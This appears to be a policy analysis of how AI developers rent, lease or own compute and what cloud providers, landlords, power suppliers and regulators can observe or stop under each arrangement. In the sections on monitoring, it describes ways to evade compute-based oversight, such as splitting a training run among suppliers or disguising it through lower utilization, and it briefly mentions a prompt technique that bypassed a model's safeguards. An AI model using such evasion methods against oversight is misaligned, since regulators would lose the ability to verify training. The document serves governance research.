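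**Obsolete chips.** Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, Parekh reports. SpaceX is seeking new tenants at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below the market rate. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 have fallen 24% since mid-October, according to an index of actual deals. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. One cause is a new US rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which may send more chips to the United States.

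These prices are still high for an owner. At $5 an hour, a megawatt of H200s brings in about $30 million a year, several times the cost of its electricity and building. Rents for Nvidia's B200 had fallen from their peak but were still 48% higher than in late August. An owner that paid for new chips at the peak could lose heavily if rents kept falling. A tenant can avoid that loss only if its lease is short. Anthropic can't cancel its five-year Broadcom leases, so it carries much of the risk on those chips without owning them.

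### Owning more as revenue grows

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that an increasing portion of its compute investment will take the form of capital expenditures "and other commitments, including lease obligations". Because this includes leases, Anthropic could meet the prediction without buying any buildings.

The strongest argument for ownership is how much it saves. At a saving of $7.5 million per megawatt each year, a developer that owned 5 gigawatts instead of renting them would save more than $37 billion a year, and it would no longer depend on competitors for machines. Revenue could grow fast enough to pay for this. Peterson thinks Anthropic could earn more than $200 billion a year from 7 gigawatts, even at lower token prices. A company that large could also keep its chips busy by switching them between research and serving customers.

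Anthropic's revenue is still far too low to buy the compute it is expected to need. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $6 billion left after paying for compute, before salaries and other costs. At that rate it would have $24 billion a year, enough to buy about 0.6 gigawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt. The 5 gigawatts that Broadcom expects Anthropic to need in 2027 would cost about $190 billion. Anthropic would have to borrow most of that or raise it from shareholders. By the middle of 2026, it had bought very little equipment.

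Meta is better evidence against the expectation that developers will own more, because it could afford to own Hyperion outright but let Blue Owl's funds take 80%. SpaceX owns its data centers but has rented much of their capacity to competitors. OpenAI's Georgia campus would support the expectation if OpenAI took ownership of it.

### Staying tenants because others can pay

*OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) describes OpenAI's lease as "sealing its pivot from building to renting compute". Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic concluded that labs probably won't need to raise the full cost of their data centers themselves, based on the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's chips and buildings.

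Developers have the strongest case for continuing to rent compute if outside capital keeps getting cheaper. Each deal that performs well gives lenders a record they can use to judge the next one. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia wants to turn project-by-project financing into a repeatable process, in which institutions lend long-term money against customers' commitments and the expected resale value of the chips. The headline figure is $500 billion, but the parties haven't completed the final agreements, and the money is not a single fund that developers can draw on.

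The program that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone launched in June has a similar target of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of equipment would cost about $700 billion. The first deal covers a little over 1 gigawatt. The second, if it belongs to the same program, would add about 1.5 gigawatts, which would leave about seven-eighths of the target without announced financing.

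Outside money has so far been plentiful but not especially cheap. Anthropic's financing costs appear to have risen between the two deals, and OpenAI needed Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio. The hyperscalers are also close to the limit of what their own earnings can pay for. Epoch AI projected in June that their combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, but they may become choosier about building for tenants.

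A hyperscaler may well have lower costs than OpenAI, but a tenant benefits only if the hyperscaler charges less as a result. Peterson's $16 million figure suggests that suppliers were keeping much of the difference in 2026. If the oversupply lasts, competition could force them to pass more of their savings on to tenants.

### Gaining control through direct leases

Anthropic has stated this view most clearly, telling investors that Anthropic Direct should "represent a growing share" of its compute investments. Peterson expects "more vertical integration down to the power" and sees OpenAI following a similar strategy in Georgia and with SB Energy.

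A direct lease gives a developer most of the savings of ownership, while someone else provides the capital. It can also limit hold-up, as Williamson described, because a long contract that neither side can easily cancel protects the tenant from a sudden rent increase and the landlord from an empty building. According to Macquarie, each Theseus site will be "purpose-built" for Anthropic. A developer that can choose the chips, the layout and the jobs may have little need for legal ownership.

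Most of the large new agreements of 2026 fit this pattern at least in part, including the Broadcom chip leases, Theseus, TeraWulf's Kentucky lease and OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio. But these agreements are mostly for future capacity, and direct facilities probably still supply only a small part of what Anthropic uses. Anthropic also signed very large contracts with the cloud companies that year, so direct leasing has added to cloud rental without replacing it.

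Direct leasing is the most likely arrangement for new dedicated capacity through 2028. The contracts already exist, and the cost figures show that it is cheaper than renting from a neocloud. It could still fail if the sites open late or if developers struggle to do the work that cloud companies used to do for them.

### Forecasts of how much compute developers will use

Published forecasts mostly cover how much compute developers will use or how much companies will spend. Only the 20-gigawatt financing plan describes who would legally own the compute, and under that plan the owners would be investment vehicles.

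| Forecast | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026 | Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI | May 2026 |
| OpenAI reaches "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 | OpenAI's internal forecast | Reported May 2026 |
| Two developers' share of world compute rises from 20% to about 80% within five years | Epoch AI, as an illustration | May 2026 |
| Hyperscalers spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027 | Epoch AI | June 2026 |
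| AI chip shipments rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027 | JPMorgan | June 2026 |
| Investors finance more than 20 GW of equipment through 2028 | Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone | June 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together exceed 100 GW by 2030 | Dylan Patel | Mid-2026 |
| Anthropic exceeds 30 GW by the end of the decade | Peterson | September 2026 |

Epoch AI's illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic using 20% of the world's AI compute. It assumes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third annually and reaches about 84% after five years (20% × (4/3)⁵). The result depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates. If their share grew by 20% a year instead, it would reach about 50%. If their compute only tripled each year, as OpenAI's may have done in 2025 according to the estimate based on its spending,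 their share wouldn't change.

Even at 80%, OpenAI and Anthropic might own very little. If they rented all their compute, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and a few investment vehicles would own nearly all of it. The forecast does imply that suppliers would have fewer alternative customers, which would reduce their leverage over the two developers and weaken one of the developers' reasons to own compute.

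Growth in compute would also have to slow at some point. Epoch AI notes that once the leading developers used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if total capital spending more than doubled every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Patel's forecast of 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would require OpenAI and Anthropic to double their combined capacity every year, from about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is slower than OpenAI's recent growth, since its capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Paying for the expansion would be harder. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra 97 gigawatts would cost about $3.7 trillion over five years, or almost as much each year as all the hyperscalers together expect to spend in 2026.

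Under this forecast, the choice between owning and renting could also limit growth. If OpenAI supplied half of the 100 gigawatts and grew steadily, it would use about 75 gigawatt-years of compute from 2026 through 2030. That would cost about $1.2 trillion at Peterson's rental price, $720 billion through direct leases at $9.6 million per megawatt, or $640 billion at Epoch AI's owner's cost. OpenAI has projected about $750 billion of compute spending over the period, which would be enough only if it paid close to the owner's cost. Newer chips could change all three cost estimates.

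Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. The falling rents in November show that shortages can ease quickly, though they don't disprove this estimate. If shortages eased for long, developers would have less reason to sign 20-year leases.

### What to watch for

Contract terms and developers' spending on equipment are better evidence for or against the three expectations than new multi-gigawatt announcements. An announcement alone won't support any of the three, because developers announce cloud contracts, leases and their own construction projects in much the same way.

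| Expectation | Evidence that would favor it | When it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers own more | OpenAI takes title to the Georgia campus or buys the chips for Ohio; Anthropic's equipment purchases grow faster than its lease payments | Anthropic's quarterly reports; both OpenAI sites are due to start in 2028 |
| Developers remain ordinary tenants | Long-term rents fall toward the owner's cost; developers renew cloud contracts and postpone direct sites | 2027, when many more chips arrive and customers can leave SpaceX |
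| Developers gain control through leases | Direct sites open on schedule; Theseus borrows without an outside guarantor; direct capacity grows faster than cloud capacity | 2027 and 2028 |

Anthropic's first TPU leases will provide another test when they end in about 2031. If Anthropic buys the racks and keeps running them, it will own old chips. If it returns them and leases new ones, the SPV will have to find another user for the old racks or sell them at the market price for five-year-old TPUs.

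## What operators can see and stop under each arrangement

If developers lease more buildings and chips directly, cloud companies, which operator-based enforcement relies on, will run a smaller share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's machines. How much this would weaken enforcement depends on what a cloud company can learn about its customers' work, and on whether a landlord, contractor or chip owner could learn as much.

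### The case for enforcing rules through compute providers

Governments had begun to require developers to report large training runs and safety test results, but had few ways to check these reports. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could help, partly because few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have few to supervise. Governments already rely on banks and airlines in this way. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

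The paper proposes four roles for providers and considers which of them were technically feasible in early 2024.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect models and data from theft | Good against opportunistic attackers, poor against expert ones such as state-backed hackers |
| Record-keeping | Keep records of who used how much compute | High; providers already did much of this |
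| Verification | Check the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely for large jobs; checking the code or data would require reading it |
| Enforcement | Limit or refuse compute | High for whole accounts; not possible for one particular model without seeing code or data |

Suppose a law required developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A provider would ask for proof of notification before handing over a cluster large enough for such a run. If the customer said it was training several small models, the provider would check this claim against its own records. If the records looked more like one large run, the provider could ask for an explanation or alert the regulator. To protect confidentiality, it could report only suspected violations.

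A provider that is able to cut off a customer may not have the right to do so. Heim and colleagues think the US government would need new legal powers to make providers halt training runs, along with a process for appeals. Without such a law, a provider that stopped a customer's training run could be breaking its contract.

### What a provider can observe

Billing records are the most reliable evidence. They show who pays, which chips the customer rents, and for how long. A customer can give a false name, but it can hardly hide from its supplier how many chips it rents.

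Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines, mainly to find faults. Some record what happens inside each machine, such as how busy the chips' cores and memory are. Six cloud companies, large and small, told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collected this kind of data to understand customers' work and improve their services.

Providers normally can't see the code, the training data or the model, so they have to infer what the customer is doing. In 2024, a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, produced regular traffic patterns between them, and exchanged little data with the internet. Serving a model to the public looks different, partly because requests and answers constantly pass in and out.

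Software can learn to recognize these patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Classifying jobs in real data centers would be harder, because the researchers had mostly created the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. A 5% error rate would mean 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs, which is too many if each could lead to an investigation.

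Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those answers is inference, so part of a training run can look like serving users. A developer could also disguise a run deliberately, for example by using its chips less efficiently, but the wasted compute would be expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars or more.

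Confidential computing might eventually let providers check more without reading customers' files. The H100 and some other chips have a protected area that can produce a verifiable statement about the code or data inside it. A developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test without revealing the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this use in commercial data centers.

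### Estimating the size of a training run

An operator can estimate the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilization. Utilization here means the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is lower than the share of time they are busy.

Heim and colleagues use the example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.78 million seconds:

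60,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (7.78 × 10⁶) × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The paper presents this as roughly what a developer would need to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. At the H100's peak speed, the same chips would pass the threshold in 57 days, and about 38,000 of them would be enough to pass it in 90 days.

| Assumption about the 60,000 chips | Operations in 90 days |
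|---|---|
| 100% utilization (upper limit for 16-bit training) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilization | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 34% utilization | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% utilization | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 34% utilization, all in faster 8-bit operations | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

An operator that knew only the number of chips and the hours could therefore calculate the upper limit but couldn't be sure that the customer had passed the threshold. In this example, the customer would pass it if utilization was above about 22%. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips execute, which would narrow the range, but an operator needs access to the machines to read the counters.

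The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also very low compared with the capacity of the clusters developers now use. At 34% utilization, Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, could perform that many operations in 12 days, and OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could do so in two days. Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly for inference, so if SpaceX counted only total operations, it might report a possible training run every couple of weeks when Anthropic was only answering users. To avoid this, an operator would have to distinguish training from inference.

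### Cloud rental and dedicated clusters

In an ordinary cloud rental, one company can do most of what Heim and colleagues propose. It knows the customer, supplies the machines and runs the software that assigns them. It can refuse a request for a large cluster, reduce the customer's capacity, stop a suspicious job or close the account.

A company that rents out a whole cluster sees less of how the customer uses it. Oracle knows how many chips OpenAI has at Abilene and can measure their power and network traffic. But if OpenAI schedules its own jobs, Oracle sees only the total compute used, not how OpenAI divides it. The same total could come from one large training run, dozens of experiments or answering ChatGPT users. Network traffic would help distinguish these, because machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job.

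The provider keeps some control even when it rents out bare-metal machines, where the customer manages all the software. It runs the network, so it can see which machines communicate and can disconnect them. Stopping one job without stopping the others would be harder, because the provider would first have to work out which machines the job was using.

Cutting off a dedicated cluster would also cost the provider much more. If Amazon disconnected its Indiana campus, it would idle an entire site it built for Anthropic, so it would probably want a clear legal order first.

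### Direct leases and chips owned by an SPV

Under a direct lease, the developer takes over much of what the cloud company did, and several other companies may share the rest. A landlord that runs only the building knows who the tenant is and how much power it uses, but may not know which chips are inside or have access to the network.

A landlord could still roughly estimate a tenant's compute from its electricity. With 100 megawatts of IT power, a developer could run about 70,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Over 90 days at 34% utilization, those chips would perform between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The landlord would know that its tenant had enough compute for a reportable run, but not whether the tenant had done one.

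Power readings might also help identify the type of work. Some researchers have classified computing jobs from power use alone, about as accurately as with other methods. A landlord's meter would be less informative, though, if it combined the power use of several jobs.

A contractor such as Fluidstack could know more. If its staff install and repair the machines, they know how many chips there are and may be able to see the machines' activity. How much Fluidstack could report depends on which systems Anthropic lets it administer. Fluidstack is a separate company, but five of its projects depend on Anthropic as the user, so it has a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

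A landlord can stop a training run by switching off the power, but that would also stop everything else in the building, possibly including services that millions of people use. A contractor might be able to shut down individual racks, or could withdraw its staff and let the cluster slowly deteriorate. A cloud company can reduce one customer's capacity for a few days while a regulator asks questions, which neither a landlord nor a contractor can easily do.

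The SPV that owns the chips is in a worse position to monitor the developer. It should know how many chips it bought, what type they are and where they went, which could help a regulator check the developer's account of its equipment. But it doesn't run the machines and, while Anthropic pays the rent, appears to have no say over them. If the law treated the SPV as the "provider" because it holds title, the duty would fall on a company with almost no means of carrying it out.

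Responsibility for security also shifts. Cloud companies normally guard the site, update the hardware's built-in software and protect the network, while customers secure their own accounts and data. Under a direct lease, the landlord may provide only guards and locks, leaving the rest to the developer or its contractor. This could improve security if the developer protects its models better than a small cloud company would. By contrast, a developer that serves the same model through many suppliers has to keep copies in more places, which gives attackers more targets.

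### Developers that run their own machines

Google can see more of what happens in its data centers than any outside provider could, because it also has the code, the data and the researchers' plans. But a regulator would rely on Google to report its own violations. Google's cloud division and DeepMind are separate, which might help with internal checks, but both answer to the same executives.

When an AI company owns and runs its own data center, the electricity supplier may be the only outside company with a continuous record of the site's activity. If OpenAI ended up owning and running its Georgia campus, Georgia Power would know how much electricity the campus used. It would know even less than a landlord would about the work inside, and could stop that work only by cutting off the electricity.

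| Arrangement | Who could report | Who could cut service | Independent of the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Cloud company, on the customer, total compute and probable type of work | Cloud company, even for a single job | Separate company, but may be an investor or rival |
| Dedicated cluster | Cloud company, on total compute, power and network patterns | Cloud company, by disconnecting machines | Separate company, but the site may have only one customer |
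| Direct lease with a contracted operator | Landlord on power; contractor on chips and perhaps their activity | Landlord for the building; contractor perhaps for individual racks | Separate companies that depend on the developer's payments |
| Chips owned by an SPV | SPV, on the number and type of chips; others as under a direct lease | Landlord or contractor; the SPV only after a default | Separate owner that depends on the rent |
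| Full ownership | Developer; electricity supplier on total power | Developer; electricity supplier for the whole site | Only the electricity supplier |

### How independent are cloud companies?

If OpenAI understated the size of a training run at Abilene, Oracle's records might reveal the discrepancy. Integration can remove this check because the developer and the provider are the same company. In that case, Heim and colleagues suggest that governments may need whistleblower programs or direct inspections.

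Enforcement by outside operators already had a large gap before Anthropic opened its first directly leased facility, because Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly used their own companies' data centers.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI developers they supply with computing power, so they weren't neutral providers. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and a developer with close ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain when the developer makes rapid progress. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024.

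These ties are a good reason for a regulator to audit the cloud companies and penalize false reports, but having a second company involved is still useful. Banks also profit from the customers they have to monitor, and governments still require them to report suspicious payments. If two companies have to agree on a false report, more people know about it, and either company could expose it. When a developer moves to a cluster it runs itself, a regulator loses that protection, even if the old cloud provider was far from neutral.

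A cloud company that trains its own models could also use its monitoring duties to learn when a rival is training a new model and how large it is. A law could require the provider to keep the monitoring staff separate from its AI lab, or to give the records only to the regulator. Heim and colleagues also suggest reducing conflicts through antitrust law or limits on how companies compete with customers of their own platforms.

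### When each operator sees only part

Each of Anthropic's many suppliers could report accurately and still miss much of what Anthropic does.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 60,000 H100s for 30 days at each of three suppliers in turn, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. At 34% utilization, each supplier would count about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of the 10²⁶ threshold, although the whole run would use 1.6 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues propose measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. Any of the three suppliers could then notice that its customer was computing fast enough to pass the threshold within two months.

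They also argued that evasion on this scale would be difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above what existing models use, a developer would have to split the next training run among more than ten suppliers to keep each part below it. In 2024, that many companies with enough chips were hard to find.

Reaching 10²⁶ operations is easier now. The smallest of the five Fluidstack projects for Anthropic, at 168 megawatts, could hold about three times as many H100s as a developer would need to do so in 90 days. Raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would reduce false alarms from inference but make it easier to hide a large run by splitting it among suppliers. A developer hiding a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations would need more than 50 suppliers at the lower threshold but only six at the higher one.

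Providers could share their figures, but this might reveal customers' plans or break antitrust law. Heim and colleagues propose a system that would compare usage without disclosing commercial secrets. A regulator could also collect the figures and add them up. Either way, the providers would need to use the same units and the same name for each customer, or the total would be wrong.

National borders divide the information further. A cloud company may have data centers in many countries, and one country's privacy law may forbid a report that another country requires. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would then share some of the information with the US government. They cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, as a model for a wider agreement.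 They acknowledge that countries have less reason to cooperate on AI than on money laundering, since some may want to attract developers with looser rules.

### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), mainly addressed hackers who rented American servers, but it also covered AI training.

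Under the proposal, a provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have to verify the customer's identity and find out who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. American providers would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

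Providers would have to tell the Commerce Department when they knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department planned to publish the technical definition of such a model separately and update it as the technology changed.

The proposal would have covered dedicated clusters as well as shared clouds. Its definition of a cloud service included bare-metal servers and services in which the provider only had to keep the machines available, so Oracle's service at Abilene would probably have counted.

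The proposal applied to computing "offered to a consumer", so it almost certainly would not have covered a developer running its own chips. A direct lease is harder to classify. The Commerce Department described cloud customers as using rented servers without bearing the direct cost of maintaining and operating them. If Anthropic leased chips from an SPV and administered them itself, it would take on that work, so the lease probably wouldn't count as a cloud service. If Fluidstack ran the machines for Anthropic, lawyers could argue either way.

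The distinction would have made little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the proposal exempted accounts that belonged entirely to Americans. Providers would have had to establish that a customer was American, but not to report its training runs. Heim and colleagues recommended extending customer checks to American developers for this reason. The proposal also left out the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a customer renting from one of them might have avoided the checks.

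The proposal does not appear to have become law. frtracker.app's entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final version, though this is weak evidence because the tracker is unofficial and its records are incomplete. The legal basis for the AI part has also weakened, because it came from Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a 2021 order, and the government renewed the national emergency behind that order in March 2025, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025).

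The US government has since used export controls to require some customer checks. A rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) requires the company receiving the chips to check its customers' identities and prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs.

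Until then, the US government had treated remote use of a foreign data center as outside its export controls. The law firm Wiley Rein traces that position to an official opinion from 2009 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Data centers that already served these customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

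The new rule counts data centers together if they share work and data over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked buildings. But a customer that rented separately from two unrelated operators might still stay below the limit at each.

Both export rules could push foreign data centers to learn more about their customers, but neither requires an operator in the United States to report what an American developer trains there.

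## Where rules could apply when developers run their own capacity

A government could make cloud companies and contractors responsible for reporting or stopping a training run. It could also give these duties to the developer, whoever holds the cluster, or the companies that supply the building, electricity, chips and money. Developers already have such duties in California and the European Union. Most of the others have none that relate to AI training.

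### The developer

A developer knows the size of its whole training run, even if it splits the run among suppliers that each see only a part. The main laws on developers therefore count the operations used to train a model, whoever owns the chips.

| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
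| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce serious risks | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025 |

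All of these rules rely on the developer to measure its own compute. California protects employees who report serious dangers, and the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. But neither gets records from another company showing how much compute the developer used. The EU law applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. California partly covers such models by requiring large developers to summarize for the state the risks they find from internal use.

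The state laws may not last. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected the federal government to target California's AI legislation.

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also act against a developer directly. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

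The government wrote to Anthropic, not to the cloud companies that also sold access to Fable 5. Anthropic would have had to obey whether it owned, leased or rented the chips. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique that caused the concern.

Researchers at Amazon had found that technique, which used prompts to get around the model's safeguards. Outsiders could do this wherever the model ran, so this kind of testing can continue after a developer leaves the cloud. But it works only on models that outsiders can use, so it would not have revealed a secret training run.

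The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a letter telling a company it needs a license to export a particular item. But a person who uses Fable online receives only its answers, not the model. Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that merely having access to a technology did not count as its release. A lawsuit filed on June 23 argues that the order exceeded the department's powers.

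Restricting one developer also does little if others offer the same capabilities. Anthropic found that several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that this made the restriction hard to sustain. Orders to developers are even weaker for open models. As *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

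A more regular system may be developing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a separate executive order from June 2026 expands voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". The government reportedly finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

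### Whoever holds a large cluster

Biden's order, *EO 14110*, also required anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The requirement applied if the cluster's machines were in a single data center, had a combined peak capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

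That capacity equals about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at the 16-bit speed more common in training at the time. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or in 34 days at 34% utilization.

The wording fits the new contracts better than a rule for cloud providers does. In Anthropic's TPU deals, the SPV acquires the chips and Anthropic arguably possesses them as the lessee. Both might have had to report, and the government could have compared their answers. At Abilene, Oracle would have had to report the chips that OpenAI uses.

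Each of Abilene's eight buildings can hold about 124,000 H100-equivalents, so each would exceed the threshold on its own. The smallest of the five Fluidstack sites would too if Anthropic filled it with TPUs. A developer could stay below the threshold by using many smaller data centers, but it would have to give up the sites it is now leasing.

A regulator could use a cluster report to learn where to look and to check whether a developer had enough compute for the training run it described, but the report would not show what the chips were doing. The United States does not currently require these reports. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners in September 2024, but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

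### Landlords and power suppliers

Rules could require a landlord to report who its tenants are, how much IT power each building has and which company runs the machines. They could also require it to let inspectors in, or to refuse to lease space for an unregistered cluster. The landlord would not need to understand the tenant's work to do any of this.

The EU already collects some of this information under its energy efficiency rules, which require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their size and energy use every year. That is enough power for about 350 H100s, so the rules also cover sites far smaller than those frontier developers use. The reports don't have to identify the AI developer or the type of work.

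Power companies could report unusually large customers. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 20 megawatts, including cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates electricity monitoring as very useful for finding foreign sites of that size or larger, but not for sites with 1,000 chips or fewer. Inspectors would still have to visit, because an aluminum smelter can use as much electricity as a data center.

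Texas has gone further to protect its power grid. A 2025 law, SB 6, requires new customers that need 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. A government with the legal authority could in principle use the same equipment to stop a training run, though this would also stop everything else at the site.

Some data centers won't depend on a utility. In Ohio, SB Energy plans to build both the data center and its generators, so OpenAI's landlord would also be its main power supplier. At sites where Anthropic pays for gas-fired generators, the only outside supplier might be a gas company, which would know even less about the computers.

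### Chip companies and lenders

US export controls require licenses for many sales of advanced chips to other countries, but they do not require Nvidia to report a sale to an American developer that installs the chips in the United States. A sales register could fill that gap if it also covered custom chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers site visits, video inspections and random return requests as ways to check where chips are after delivery. In a random return request, the buyer must send back chips at short notice. A buyer that had secretly passed its chips on would struggle to return the right ones. But a buyer that had kept its chips could return every one the regulator asked for and still use the rest for a prohibited training run.

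A government could also require lenders to make loans conditional on the developer following AI rules. The Equator Principles, under which banks voluntarily set environmental and social conditions when they finance large projects, are a partial precedent. If Anthropic's chip lease treated an unreported training run as a default, Broadcom could use the rights it already has when Anthropic misses payments.

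Broadcom would have little reason to do so while Anthropic was paying, because a default could trigger Broadcom's guarantee and its other business with Anthropic would suffer. Lenders would also be slow to act, because they might first have to give the developer time to fix the breach. Companies that pay for data centers from their own earnings, as Google largely does, would avoid the rule altogether.

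No AI rule of this kind appears to exist, but securities law already requires some disclosure. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's leases comes from filings that it and its suppliers had to make for investors.

### A treaty based on registers and inspection

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The institute argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in writing, which would work much like an international license.

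The limits are so low because models have become more capable for a given amount of training compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would have banned that run, while California's law and the EU's extra duties would not have covered it.

The treaty's chip rules apply to sites rather than cloud companies. Countries would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility open to inspectors. Within 120 days, they would have to submit a register of each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers where available, and network connections. They would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice.

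Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50% utilization and 8-bit precision, they would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the level that is banned. Someone could therefore run a small project on unregistered chips, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

Companies could keep owning their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would start on day 1 with sites of more than 10,000 chips, then cover those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would need up to two years to find the rest.

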